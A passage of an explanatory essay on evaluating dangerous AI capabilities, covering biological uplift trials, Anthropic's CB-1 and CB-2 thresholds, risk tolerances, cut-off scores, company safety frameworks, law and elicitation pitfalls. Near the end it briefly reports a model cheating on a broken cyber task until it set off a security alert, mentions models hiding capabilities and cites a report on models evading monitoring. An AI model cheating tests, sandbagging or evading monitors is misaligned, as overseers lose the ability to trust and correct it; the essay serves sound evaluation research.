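The simplest explanation is that the models did help and the trial was too small to show it. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them to complete the core tasks. Far fewer did in both groups, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. The finding of "no significant effect" therefore leaves open whether the models helped.

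But if exam scores translated directly into laboratory skill, the effect should have been large enough to see. It wasn't, partly because an exam and a laboratory trial measure different things. An expert writes the exam question, using the right technical terms and picking out the relevant facts. A beginner in the laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, and recognize when the model's answer is mistaken. Reflection AI's results show the same gap in written work. Beam ranked first of 13 models on the pathogen test, but nine of its ten users scored zero on their plans.

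Records from the laboratory trial show where the models' help failed. Hong and colleagues found that models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often recommended incorrect sequences and reagents for DNA assembly. Participants with access to models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the correct ones.

Participants may also have used the models badly. They had four hours of training before the trial, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph would often be the easiest way to show what had gone wrong. Participants who used the models more did no better in cell culture, perhaps because more use doesn't help or because people who were struggling asked more questions. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that some laboratory skills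 are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

Many researchers have treated tacit knowledge, or skill that is hard to put into words, as a barrier to biological weapons. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue against relying on that barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They fear that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge and inadequate benchmarks.

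Hong and colleagues' trial partly supports them. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants without models managed it. Assembling DNA and producing a virus proved much harder than expected. The experts were wrong about which steps would stop a beginner. Designers who pick a bottleneck by asking experts should treat their choice as a guess until they have watched beginners try.

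### Why an older null result doesn't clear newer models

Laboratory trials are slow compared with model releases. Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, and gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. By the time the team published its results in February 2026, Anthropic was already assessing the risks of Opus 4.6.

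Some of the obstacles participants met were specific to the models of the time. A newer model that recommends correct sequences would remove one of them. Hong and colleagues mention that specialized biology models had already reduced such errors, and they warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The virology trial of Mythos Preview also suggests that models have become more helpful since. Its users had fewer critical failures than users of Opus 4.6, which was newer than any model in the laboratory trial.

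If Opus 4 had clearly enabled beginners to complete the core tasks, evaluators could reasonably assume that a stronger model could do so too, unless its developer had removed the ability. A null result doesn't show that a stronger model would also fail to help them. To clear a late-2026 model with a trial from 2025, an evaluator would have to show that the new model is no more helpful than the old ones, and general benchmark scores make that hard to argue.

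Even a reliable estimate wouldn't settle whether the effect was acceptable. thezvi isn't very worried by a figure like 1.42, because he expects AI to speed up nearly all mental work. He worries about a speed-up of ten times or more, and above all about people becoming able to do things they couldn't do at all before.

### Anthropic's two biological thresholds in 2026

Anthropic sets separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and still depends on whether a model gives significant help to people with only basic technical skills. CB-2 covers novel weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the danger as moderately resourced groups, including teams with expert backing, causing damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

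Anthropic no longer needs a human trial to decide on safeguards for CB-1. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having CB-1 capabilities and deploys it with matching safeguards. It does the same for Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October. Because Haiku 5.5 isn't at the frontier, Anthropic ran only automated tests on it, without experts or participants. This is sensible because Haiku 5.5 gets the safeguards anyway, so a trial that found significant uplift wouldn't change that decision.

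CB-2 has been much harder to judge. In February, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 could not yet provide uplift to well-resourced groups working on novel weapons. It also placed the later Mythos 5 below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Anthropic also reworded the CB-2 threshold in 2026. It used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its August risk report, Anthropic accepts that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift, but finds that they don't meet the new threshold. Mythos 5 would probably have met the old one.

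One argument for the change is that if "significant help" includes any useful speed-up, every good research assistant will eventually cross the threshold, which will then no longer distinguish the most dangerous models. thezvi considers substitution for experts a reasonable main scenario, but worries about looking only at that path. A model could make a weapons team much faster without replacing anybody on it. He also points out that a team might be stuck on a single problem, and one good answer from a model could be enough.

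The new wording also calls for a different kind of test. Trials that compare people working with and without the model measure how much it helps them. To find out whether a model can substitute for an expert, evaluators have to compare its work with what top specialists can do, and they usually need other specialists to judge it. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that Anthropic's finding depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. As far as MCNAIR knows, the last automated test Anthropic introduced for CB-2 was an RNA sequence design task in May 2026.

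Haiku 5.5's results show how an automated test could be misleading on its own. In one part of a test, it predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic considers more capable in this area overall. But it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences, and had trouble with longer, open-ended research.

Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 doesn't reach CB-2, and in November 2026 it concluded the same about Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees about Mythos 5.2 but doubts that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

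The company's safeguards are nonetheless stricter than these findings alone would suggest. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are both CB-1 models, but Opus 5.5 has broader restrictions, which also limit biology research that could be used for good or harm. Mythos 5.2 is available only to vetted organizations, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes this restriction to the model's high capability in biology and cybersecurity.

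### Which test to run

The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence that starts with comparisons on benchmarks. If these can't show that a model is below the threshold, evaluators test for a bottleneck capability, and if no bottleneck remains, they simulate the threat. The general rule is to use cheap tests to rule a danger out, and costly trials when cheap tests no longer can. Because safeguards are sometimes cheaper than more evidence, it makes sense to consider them before each costly step:

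1. Run question sets and simulated tasks. If the model clearly lacks knowledge or skills that the threat requires, stop there.
2. If the model does well, work out whether any further result would justify leaving the safeguards off. If not, turn them on without waiting for a trial.
3. If a further result could change the decision, run a planning trial with a control group that works without the model. Poor plans from people who had enough time and training are evidence that the model doesn't help much, while good plans don't show that anyone could carry them out.
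4. Run a laboratory trial if the planning trial can't settle the matter and the decision can wait for months, or if the result would be useful for judging later models.

If Heron scored 10% on the text-only VCT, about half the experts' score, its manager would have good reason to doubt that it could help a beginner much. If it scored 55%, she couldn't use the VCT to rule that out. She estimates that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, so she should turn the filter on while she looks for better evidence. Her company might still pay for a laboratory trial, because it could run the same cheap tests on the models in the trial and learn which scores go with success in the laboratory, which would keep the trial useful after Heron was obsolete.

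New kinds of ability are an exception to the rule of starting with cheap tests and stopping if the score is low. The Frontier Model Forum advises that a new way of interacting with a model may deserve a thorough assessment if it could help with laboratory work, even when the model's general scores are below the frontier. The participants who found YouTube more useful than any single model are a good reason to take this advice seriously. A model that could watch a beginner's hands through a camera and correct mistakes as they happened might help far more than its written exam score suggests.

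## Setting the threshold

Evaluators who have a test for Heron still need to know which result should lead to action. Someone has to decide how much risk of an attack is acceptable, which level of ability would create that much risk, and which test score indicates that level. The first is a value judgment, the second depends on how attacks work, and the third is a statistical question.

Someone who picks a score because it looks high, such as 70%, makes all three choices at once. If a critic then calls 70% too lenient, nobody can tell whether she wants less risk, thinks attackers need less help to cause harm, or distrusts the test.

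### How much risk is acceptable

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries make the first choice. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should occur at most once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries use two limits like these, and a company whose risk falls between them must keep reducing it until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth.

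Regulators have set such numbers by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, by copying other industries, or by weighing costs against benefits. Copying seems to be the most common method. It gives consistent results for the risk to one person, where many regulators use the same limit of one in a million per year, but not for disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. An AI developer copying one of these limits could choose between numbers that differ by a factor of 100,000.

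Weighing costs and benefits is more principled but much harder. Maritime regulators did it by estimating society's benefit from aviation per death, using company revenue to measure that benefit. The same method would undervalue AI if much of its benefit comes from scientific discoveries that never appear in a developer's revenue.

A limit must also specify which risks it covers and over what period. US rocket launch regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards, but later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If a developer split one biological threat into ten scenarios and applied the limit meant for the whole threat to each, it would allow ten times the risk. A limit on harm within 12 months of release could exclude harm from a weapon that takes several years to develop.

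When AI adds to an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues recommend limiting the absolute increase in harm rather than the percentage increase. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would mean far more additional deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Even if each risk stays within its limit, the total may be too high. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers tend to accept or reject risks one at a time, and often don't explain how they would add them up. It is unclear, for example, whether a lower cyber risk could make up for a higher biological one.

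### From a tolerated risk to a level of ability

Koessler and colleagues propose basing the capability threshold on how much risk is tolerable. A developer or regulator first states that limit, then models how an AI system's abilities could lead to the harm, and finally looks for the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit.

Suppose attackers attempt a certain kind of attack 50 times a year, and 0.1% of attempts succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 a year, or one every 20 years. Suppose also that a regulator would tolerate an increase of at most 0.05 successful attacks a year. If the number of attempts stays the same, the success rate can at most double to 0.2%, because 50 × 0.002 = 0.10. The capability threshold is then the ability to double attackers' success rate.

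No trial could directly measure a rise in an attack's success rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, because nearly everyone in both groups would fail. But if the model helps with only one step, doubling the success rate at that step doubles the overall rate, and a trial of that step may be feasible.

The acceptable increase in the success rate depends heavily on the assumption that attempts stay fixed. If the model also encourages more people to try, and attempts rise to 80 a year, the rate can be allowed to rise only to 0.125%. At 100 attempts, no increase is acceptable.

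The same calculation shows how good the safeguards have to be. Suppose a filter denies the model's help to 80% of attackers, who still succeed 0.1% of the time. The other 20% could then succeed 0.6% of the time before the total reached 0.10. With this filter, the developer could release a model that makes attackers six times as likely to succeed, as long as the filter works as well as the developer thinks.

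If a risk model can do all this, a developer could skip the capability threshold and compare the estimated risk with the limit before each release. Koessler and colleagues see advantages in stating a limit on risk. It lets a developer judge cyber and biological dangers by the same standard, and makes it harder for staff to convince themselves afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. But the estimates are still unreliable. There is little data from past incidents, so most of the numbers come from models and expert judgment. A company that wants to launch a product also has an incentive to produce low estimates.

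They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) similarly describes capability thresholds as a compromise between risk thresholds, which are hard to estimate, and limits on training computation, which are easy to measure but less directly related to harm.

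### What makes a capability threshold usable

Gekker and colleagues set out three criteria for a capability threshold:

- It should be reasonably convenient to measure. If the threshold is "high-school level", at least an expert should be able to tell what that means.
- It should correspond strongly to the threat, with a reason why a model at this level makes the harm more likely.
- It should be easy to resolve, so that experts who see the results agree on whether the model has crossed it.

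They consider the third criterion crucial. A dispute over the threshold is a nuisance during test design, but it can prevent a decision once the results are in and everyone knows which answer would delay the launch.

One suggested threshold for the insider who wants to attack an infrastructure operator is whether the model's code can move through the network "undetected with high probability" by standard security products. This closely matches the threat, and testers can measure it on a copy of a network. But two experts could disagree about whether a model that evades detection 60% of the time meets the threshold, so it should specify a number instead of "high probability".

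Many thresholds do well on one criterion and badly on another. "Doubles attackers' success rate" closely matches the harm but is hard to measure. It is easy to tell whether a model has scored 70% on a public set of questions, but that score may have little to do with the threat. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" fits the threat, but the company has found it hard to say whether a given model crosses that line. It therefore makes sense to write the threshold in two parts: a sentence about the world that explains why the level matters, and a test result that experts have agreed to treat as reaching it.

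### Three ways to find the level

The simplest method is to measure what people can do with existing tools, without the model, and set the threshold some amount above that. Evaluators don't need to know how many attackers there are or how often they try. But they still have to choose how far above the baseline to set the threshold, and almost every useful model would cross a threshold of "any uplift".

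It is also hard to tell from a small trial which side of a threshold a model is on. The large laboratory trial of 2025 had 153 participants, and its interval still included both no effect and more than a doubling of beginners' success. If the threshold had been a doubling, the trial could not have shown whether the model had reached it.

Expert judgment is quick and can cover threats that nobody has tested, but it is easy to bias, especially if the experts know what the company hopes to hear. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people about different stages of an attack. For a biological weapon, one expert might estimate how much a model helps with acquiring the pathogen, and another how much it helps with releasing it. No single expert then controls the final estimate, although each can still be wrong, as in the laboratory trial, where experts misjudged which steps would stop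 a beginner.

A quantitative risk model combines the two methods, using data on past attacks where available and expert estimates elsewhere. It makes every number visible, but it takes far more work, and readers may mistake the guesses in a long calculation for measurements.

### SaferAI's model of cyber risk

The most detailed attempt so far is by SaferAI, an organization that works on AI risk management. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each one, they estimated the annual damage by multiplying four factors:

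- the number of attackers
- the number of attempts each attacker makes per year
- the probability that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from each success

The probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities of each step, because an attacker has to complete several, such as getting into the network and moving through it. The researchers took these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

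They first estimated each factor assuming attackers get no real help from AI, using incident data, case studies and expert review. Then they linked the factors to two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programs that pay people to find them. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark and asked, for each task, what the factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve it and all the easier ones.

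Human experts answered these questions for one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, a full set was 50 estimates per person. Each estimate included a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop and made a second round of estimates. This is a form of Delphi study, which lets experts learn from one another without forcing them to agree.

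To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. Using one expert at a time ensures that the estimates of someone who is pessimistic about every factor aren't mixed with other experts' estimates.

#### How far the experts disagreed

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so those estimates were least certain for the strongest models, which matter most for a threshold.

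Some answers suggest that the questions were hard to follow. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline the researchers supplied, and another gave the same estimate for every task linked to a factor. The experts also varied in whether they gave wider ranges when their best guess was far from the group's. The correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the group's guess was 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another.

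For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, which human experts had also estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together widened these gaps, so the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as high as the model's.

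*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, reports that the language model's estimates stayed within 3.6 percentage points when the researchers swapped one benchmark for the other. This shows that the estimates are consistent, but they could still all be too low.

#### What the model found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. The expected damage rose further when the researchers assumed a model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor explained the increases, so a test that measured only the success rate would have missed part of the risk.

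In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The rationale generated by the language model was that AI tools might hinder the attackers. But the model's ranges were also narrower than those in the original baseline, which lowers the average if the baseline allows for a few very large losses. So some of the apparent reduction probably comes from the method.

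Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet. They are clearly right, since eight of the scenarios depend on a language model's guesses, and both benchmarks measure hacking even though some attacks rely on deceiving people. The study is more useful for showing where better evidence would help. If experts broadly agree about the chance of success but not about the number of attackers, then data from police and intelligence agencies would improve the threshold more than another hacking test.

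The spread also makes it matter how expert estimates are combined. Suppose three experts think Heron would raise the success rate in the earlier example from 0.1% to 0.12%, 0.2% and 0.6%. The median is exactly at the 0.2% limit, so a developer who used it could argue that Heron is just about acceptable. But the average is 0.31%, which means 0.15 expected attacks a year instead of the permitted 0.10. If the three experts are equally credible, the average is the right one to use, because the limit is on expected attacks. One pessimist can then decide the outcome, so it's worth finding out why that expert disagrees before setting the threshold.

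### From a level of ability to a cut-off score

Once evaluators know which dangerous capability matters, they have to choose the score at which they will treat a model as having it. Suppose they have tested reference models whose capability they know from a slower, better measurement. Models with the capability average 60, and models without it average 40. Within each group, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so the two groups' scores overlap.

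A score of 50 is equally likely in both groups. At any other score *x*, the likelihood ratio is:

(probability of *x* if dangerous) / (probability of *x* if harmless) = e^(0.2 × (*x* − 50))

As before, Heron has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The manager should therefore turn the filter on if the likelihood ratio is above 9/20, or 0.45. Solving for *x* gives 50 + 5 × ln(0.45), which is 46.

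| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Cut-off score | Dangerous models that score below it | Harmless models that score above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 46 | 8% | 27% |
| 100 times | 38 | about 1% | 58% |

Both rows use the same test and models, and the scores alone cannot determine which row is right. A manager who is more worried about a miss needs a lower cut-off and has to accept a filter on more than half of the harmless models.

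Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models like Heron are dangerous, and that missing a dangerous model counts 20 times as much as flagging a harmless one. A cut-off of 46 then gives a total loss of about 410. Many people would instead put the cut-off at 50, halfway between the groups, which would miss 16 dangerous models and flag 143 harmless ones, for a total loss of about 460. The difference is modest, so small errors in the 20-to-1 ratio don't matter much. Each doubling of the ratio lowers the cut-off by about 3.5 points.

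A better test helps much more. If the standard deviation were 5 instead of 10, the best cut-off would be 49, with about 1% misses and 4% false alarms. Part of the spread comes from chance, and testers can shrink that part by adding questions or repeating the test. The rest comes from real differences between models that the test doesn't capture.

This calculation is weakest in its data on dangerous reference models, because there may be very few of them. If their true average were 55, the best cut-off would be 42, and a cut-off of 46 would miss 18% of dangerous models instead of the expected 8%. If Heron's score is close to the cut-off, collecting more evidence or turning the filter on is more sensible than arguing about a single point.

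*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that thresholds are meaningful only if the evaluation behind them is rigorous. Its recommendations include enough scenarios to cover the main threats, enough participants, and checks for models that might hide what they can do. Without these, a dangerous model can score 40 for reasons unrelated to its ability.

### Early-warning margins

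The manager can use the cut-off of 46 to decide what to do about the model she has just tested, but it leaves her no time to prepare for the next one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that developers can't run evaluations constantly, so they set a safety buffer below the capability threshold. They measure the buffer in months or in "effective compute", a measure of training computation that also accounts for better algorithms. They then choose test results that show a model is still at least that far from the threshold.

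Suppose that scores rise by 2 points a month among Heron's successors, the next full assessment is three months away, and new safeguards take two months to install. The developer then needs a margin of five months, or 10 points, so it should set the early-warning threshold at 36. About two-thirds of harmless models would score above that. This false-alarm rate would be bad for a threshold that delays a release, but it is tolerable for one that only triggers a fuller test and a plan.

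A margin based on average progress can be too small if one model improves suddenly. For example, on OpenAI's test of newly disclosed browser flaws, Astra scored more than three times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer expecting steady gains of a few points would not have anticipated that jump.

The European Union's Code of Practice, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, calls for a safety margin that covers weaknesses in the assessment and in the safeguards as well as the speed of progress. Testers may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, someone may improve the model after the assessment, and users may find a way around the filter. If better prompting could add another 4 points to Heron's score, the early-warning threshold should be 32 instead of 36.

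The test also has to measure the margin. Gekker and colleagues recommend including tasks at the critical level and somewhat below it. If every task is as hard as the real attack, models may score zero until the first one succeeds, and the developer will get no warning that models are approaching the threshold.

### How far company practice falls short

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. On the criteria for risk tolerance and thresholds, the median was 17%, and the highest score was OpenAI's 28%.

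None of the companies stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI names more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse, again without a probability.

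The thresholds are often vague. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what counts as meaningful. No company fully justified its claim that the planned safeguards would keep the remaining risk below its tolerance, which is hard to do without a stated tolerance.

Some policies became less specific. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the pace of progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration in AI research, and version 3.0 left the number out. xAI dropped specific capability thresholds from the final version of its framework in August 2025. Its Grok 4 model, released the month before, exceeded the cyber thresholds in the draft. Stelling and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons for such changes, but outsiders can't tell whether they do unless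 the companies explain the changes.

These scores need some caution because SaferAI, which carried out the assessment, took its criteria from a risk management framework it helped to develop, so companies that take a different approach will do badly. It also helped to write the policy of G42, which came third. The researchers judged only what companies promise in their policies, not what they do, and they scored a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. But the central finding doesn't depend on the scoring, since anyone can read the twelve policies and check whether they state an acceptable probability of harm.

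One possible excuse, which has some merit, is that nobody yet knows how to set these numbers. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would still score only 39% for risk analysis and thresholds, compared with 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that good methods for analyzing risk may not exist yet, whereas companies could copy good governance from banks or nuclear operators. The excuse is less convincing for Google DeepMind and xAI, which published numbers and then removed them.

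### What the law requires

The European Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing them on August 2, 2026.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign the code commit to specifying when they would accept a systemic risk and to using these criteria to decide whether to go ahead with developing or releasing a model. They must define their risk tiers in advance. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that this prevents a company from adjusting its tolerance just before a release. However, Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave out the safety margin the code calls for.

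California's SB 53 puts more weight on disclosure. Large developers' published frameworks must also cover models they use only internally, and the state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company can clearly break a promise to act at a score of 46, but probably not a promise to act on "meaningful uplift," so the law may reward vague thresholds unless the state requires a minimum level of detail.

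California can still decide how much detail to require. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report co-written by Ziosi, lists this among the choices the state faces in implementing the law. The decision will also matter elsewhere, since the law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

### Who may decide what risk is acceptable

Both the code and the California law leave the first choice of threshold to developers. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi and colleagues point out. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are also the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds for AI, but they encourage companies to start experimenting with thresholds now. The developer would earn the revenue from a release even though the public would suffer most of the harm from an attack.

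According to *Trust but Verify*, the main reason for relying on developers is that AI changes so quickly that early rules could lock in bad policies, and the companies have much of the technical knowledge. SB 53 therefore leaves the companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

This is a good argument for letting developers choose tests and cut-off scores, which go out of date quickly, but a much weaker one for letting them choose the acceptable risk. Knowing more about its model doesn't make a company a better judge of how many deaths other people should tolerate. Koessler and colleagues also note that a limit on risk needs revising less often than a list of required safeguards, because companies are free to find new ways to meet it.

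Developers know what their models can do and how people use them, but governments have the intelligence on who might attack and which systems are vulnerable. Anyone who wants to know whether attackers make 50 attempts a year or 500 will probably have to ask a government.

To set public limits, officials would have to put a value on lives and decide how cautious to be when the evidence is poor, and people disagree deeply about both. Officials would also need enough expertise to check companies' estimates, or companies could meet any limit by giving low estimates. And because people can use the same model anywhere, a limit set in California or Brussels would affect many people who have no vote there. But companies already make these judgments for everyone whenever they release a model, without having to state them.

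The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, also thinks that setting risk thresholds should involve parties from different stages of an AI system's life. Company policies show little sign of this so far. Stelling and colleagues gave almost every company a zero for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept.

Competition is another reason for a common limit. Several policies allow a company to take its rivals' behavior into account, so the least careful developer can lead the others to weaken their safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 policy, for example, said the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them. A company that keeps a strict threshold may also lose customers to one that doesn't. A regulator can prevent this among the companies it covers by setting one limit for all of them. It could decide that the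 public should bear at most 0.05 extra attacks a year without knowing anything about Heron, and leave the developer to show that Heron stays below that limit.

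## Running the test so that a low score means something

A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, but a failure does not prove that a model lacks the ability. The testers may have given it poor tools, stopped it early or set an impossible task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. This is a problem for release decisions, because a manager who leaves a filter off is relying on an upper bound.

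The linked test for Heron shows how much a faulty set-up matters. The manager turns the filter on if the probability that Heron is dangerous is above 4.8%. A pass, meaning a score low enough to look harmless, lowers that probability from 10% to 2.2%. If there is a 10% chance that the testers have made a mistake that would let any model pass, a pass lowers it only to 3.1%. If that chance is above about 29%, the probability stays above 4.8% even after a pass, so she has to turn the filter on whatever the result.

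### Weak prompts and tools

Much of elicitation is improving the prompt, the tools and the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and returns the results. Barnett and Thiergart's main example is a test of whether models can exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them in the original test. With a scaffold from a later project, Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

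Transcripts of failed runs often show that elicitation was poor. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) mentions models that give up too early, format the answer incorrectly or lack a crucial tool. Real users can fix these problems, so testers should fix them and run the test again.

Another sign is that a different team gets a much higher score from the same model. On a subset of RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 from its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset. The gap between the two teams' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Stein-Perlman takes this as evidence that Anthropic was underestimating what its models could do.

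Anthropic had already cautioned that its scores "are not directly comparable to METR's reported scores". Stein-Perlman assumes that the real reason for the discrepancy is weaker elicitation. He allows that there may be a good reason, but thinks Anthropic should give it. The caveat would be fair if, say, the teams used different time limits. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether 0.24 was close to the best Sonnet 3.7 could do or less than half of it.

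The score on Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability rose even more. The company first reported about 0.15 from single attempts, then recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. The higher figure is more relevant if users can tell a good result from a bad one and keep the best.

### Too little computation

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores depend on the computation a model may use during a test. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) than published tests usually allow, and let the models submit answers repeatedly.

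| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repair | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

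Raising the limits improved scores on the two software benchmarks only a little, partly because their usual limits are already high. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as the limit rose, while newer ones generally kept improving. A limit that was high enough for Heron's predecessor may therefore be too low for Heron.

Cyber tests need particular care. All ten models that AISI had tested on 71 capture-the-flag puzzles were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so a model that failed a puzzle might have solved it with more tokens.

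Runs that end at the token limit suggest, but don't prove, that the limit is too low. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit the limit on about 81% of the Cybench tasks it failed, yet a much larger budget barely raised its success rate. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench rose with spending, but on a second security benchmark the best model used roughly a tenth as many tokens as some weaker ones. Testers can check whether the limit is too low by plotting the score against the budget. If the curve is still rising at the limit, they haven't reached the model's best performance. If it is flat, they should still check whether a timeout or a turn cap is the cause.

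Feedback also affects scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they weren't. An attacker can usually see whether an exploit has worked, so a cyber test should provide that feedback, but a beginner growing a cell culture may not learn that it is failing until much later.

### Refusals and broken tasks

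Many tests count a refusal as a wrong answer, which can make a cautious model look incapable. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research, describes a test in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, and AISI left those runs out of the score.

Suppose a model refuses in 64 of 100 runs and succeeds in 18 of the other 36. It scores 18% if refusals count as failures and 50% if the testers leave them out. The 50% figure is closer to what someone could achieve after getting past the refusals, although it is too high if the model refused the hardest tasks most often. Testing a version of the model without safeguards avoids much of this guesswork. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organization FAR.AI, recommends publishing results both with and without safeguards. Results without them show what a person with stolen weights could do,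 and results with them show whether the safeguards work.

Any model can score zero on a broken task. AISI misconfigured one cyber test, making it impossible to solve, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it triggered a security alert. If it had given up instead, its zero would have looked like any other failure. Testers should be suspicious of a task that every model fails, especially if some of those models solve harder ones. They can catch many broken tasks beforehand by having a person complete each one.

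### Too few trials

Suppose a model attempts a dangerous task 30 times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of 30 failures is (1 − *p*)^30. This equals 0.05 when *p* is about 9.5%, so at 95% confidence, 30 failures cannot rule out a true success rate of up to 9.5%. Ruling out a rate of 5% takes 59 trials without a success.

| Trials, all failed | Highest success rate still allowed | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts at that rate |
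|---|---|---|
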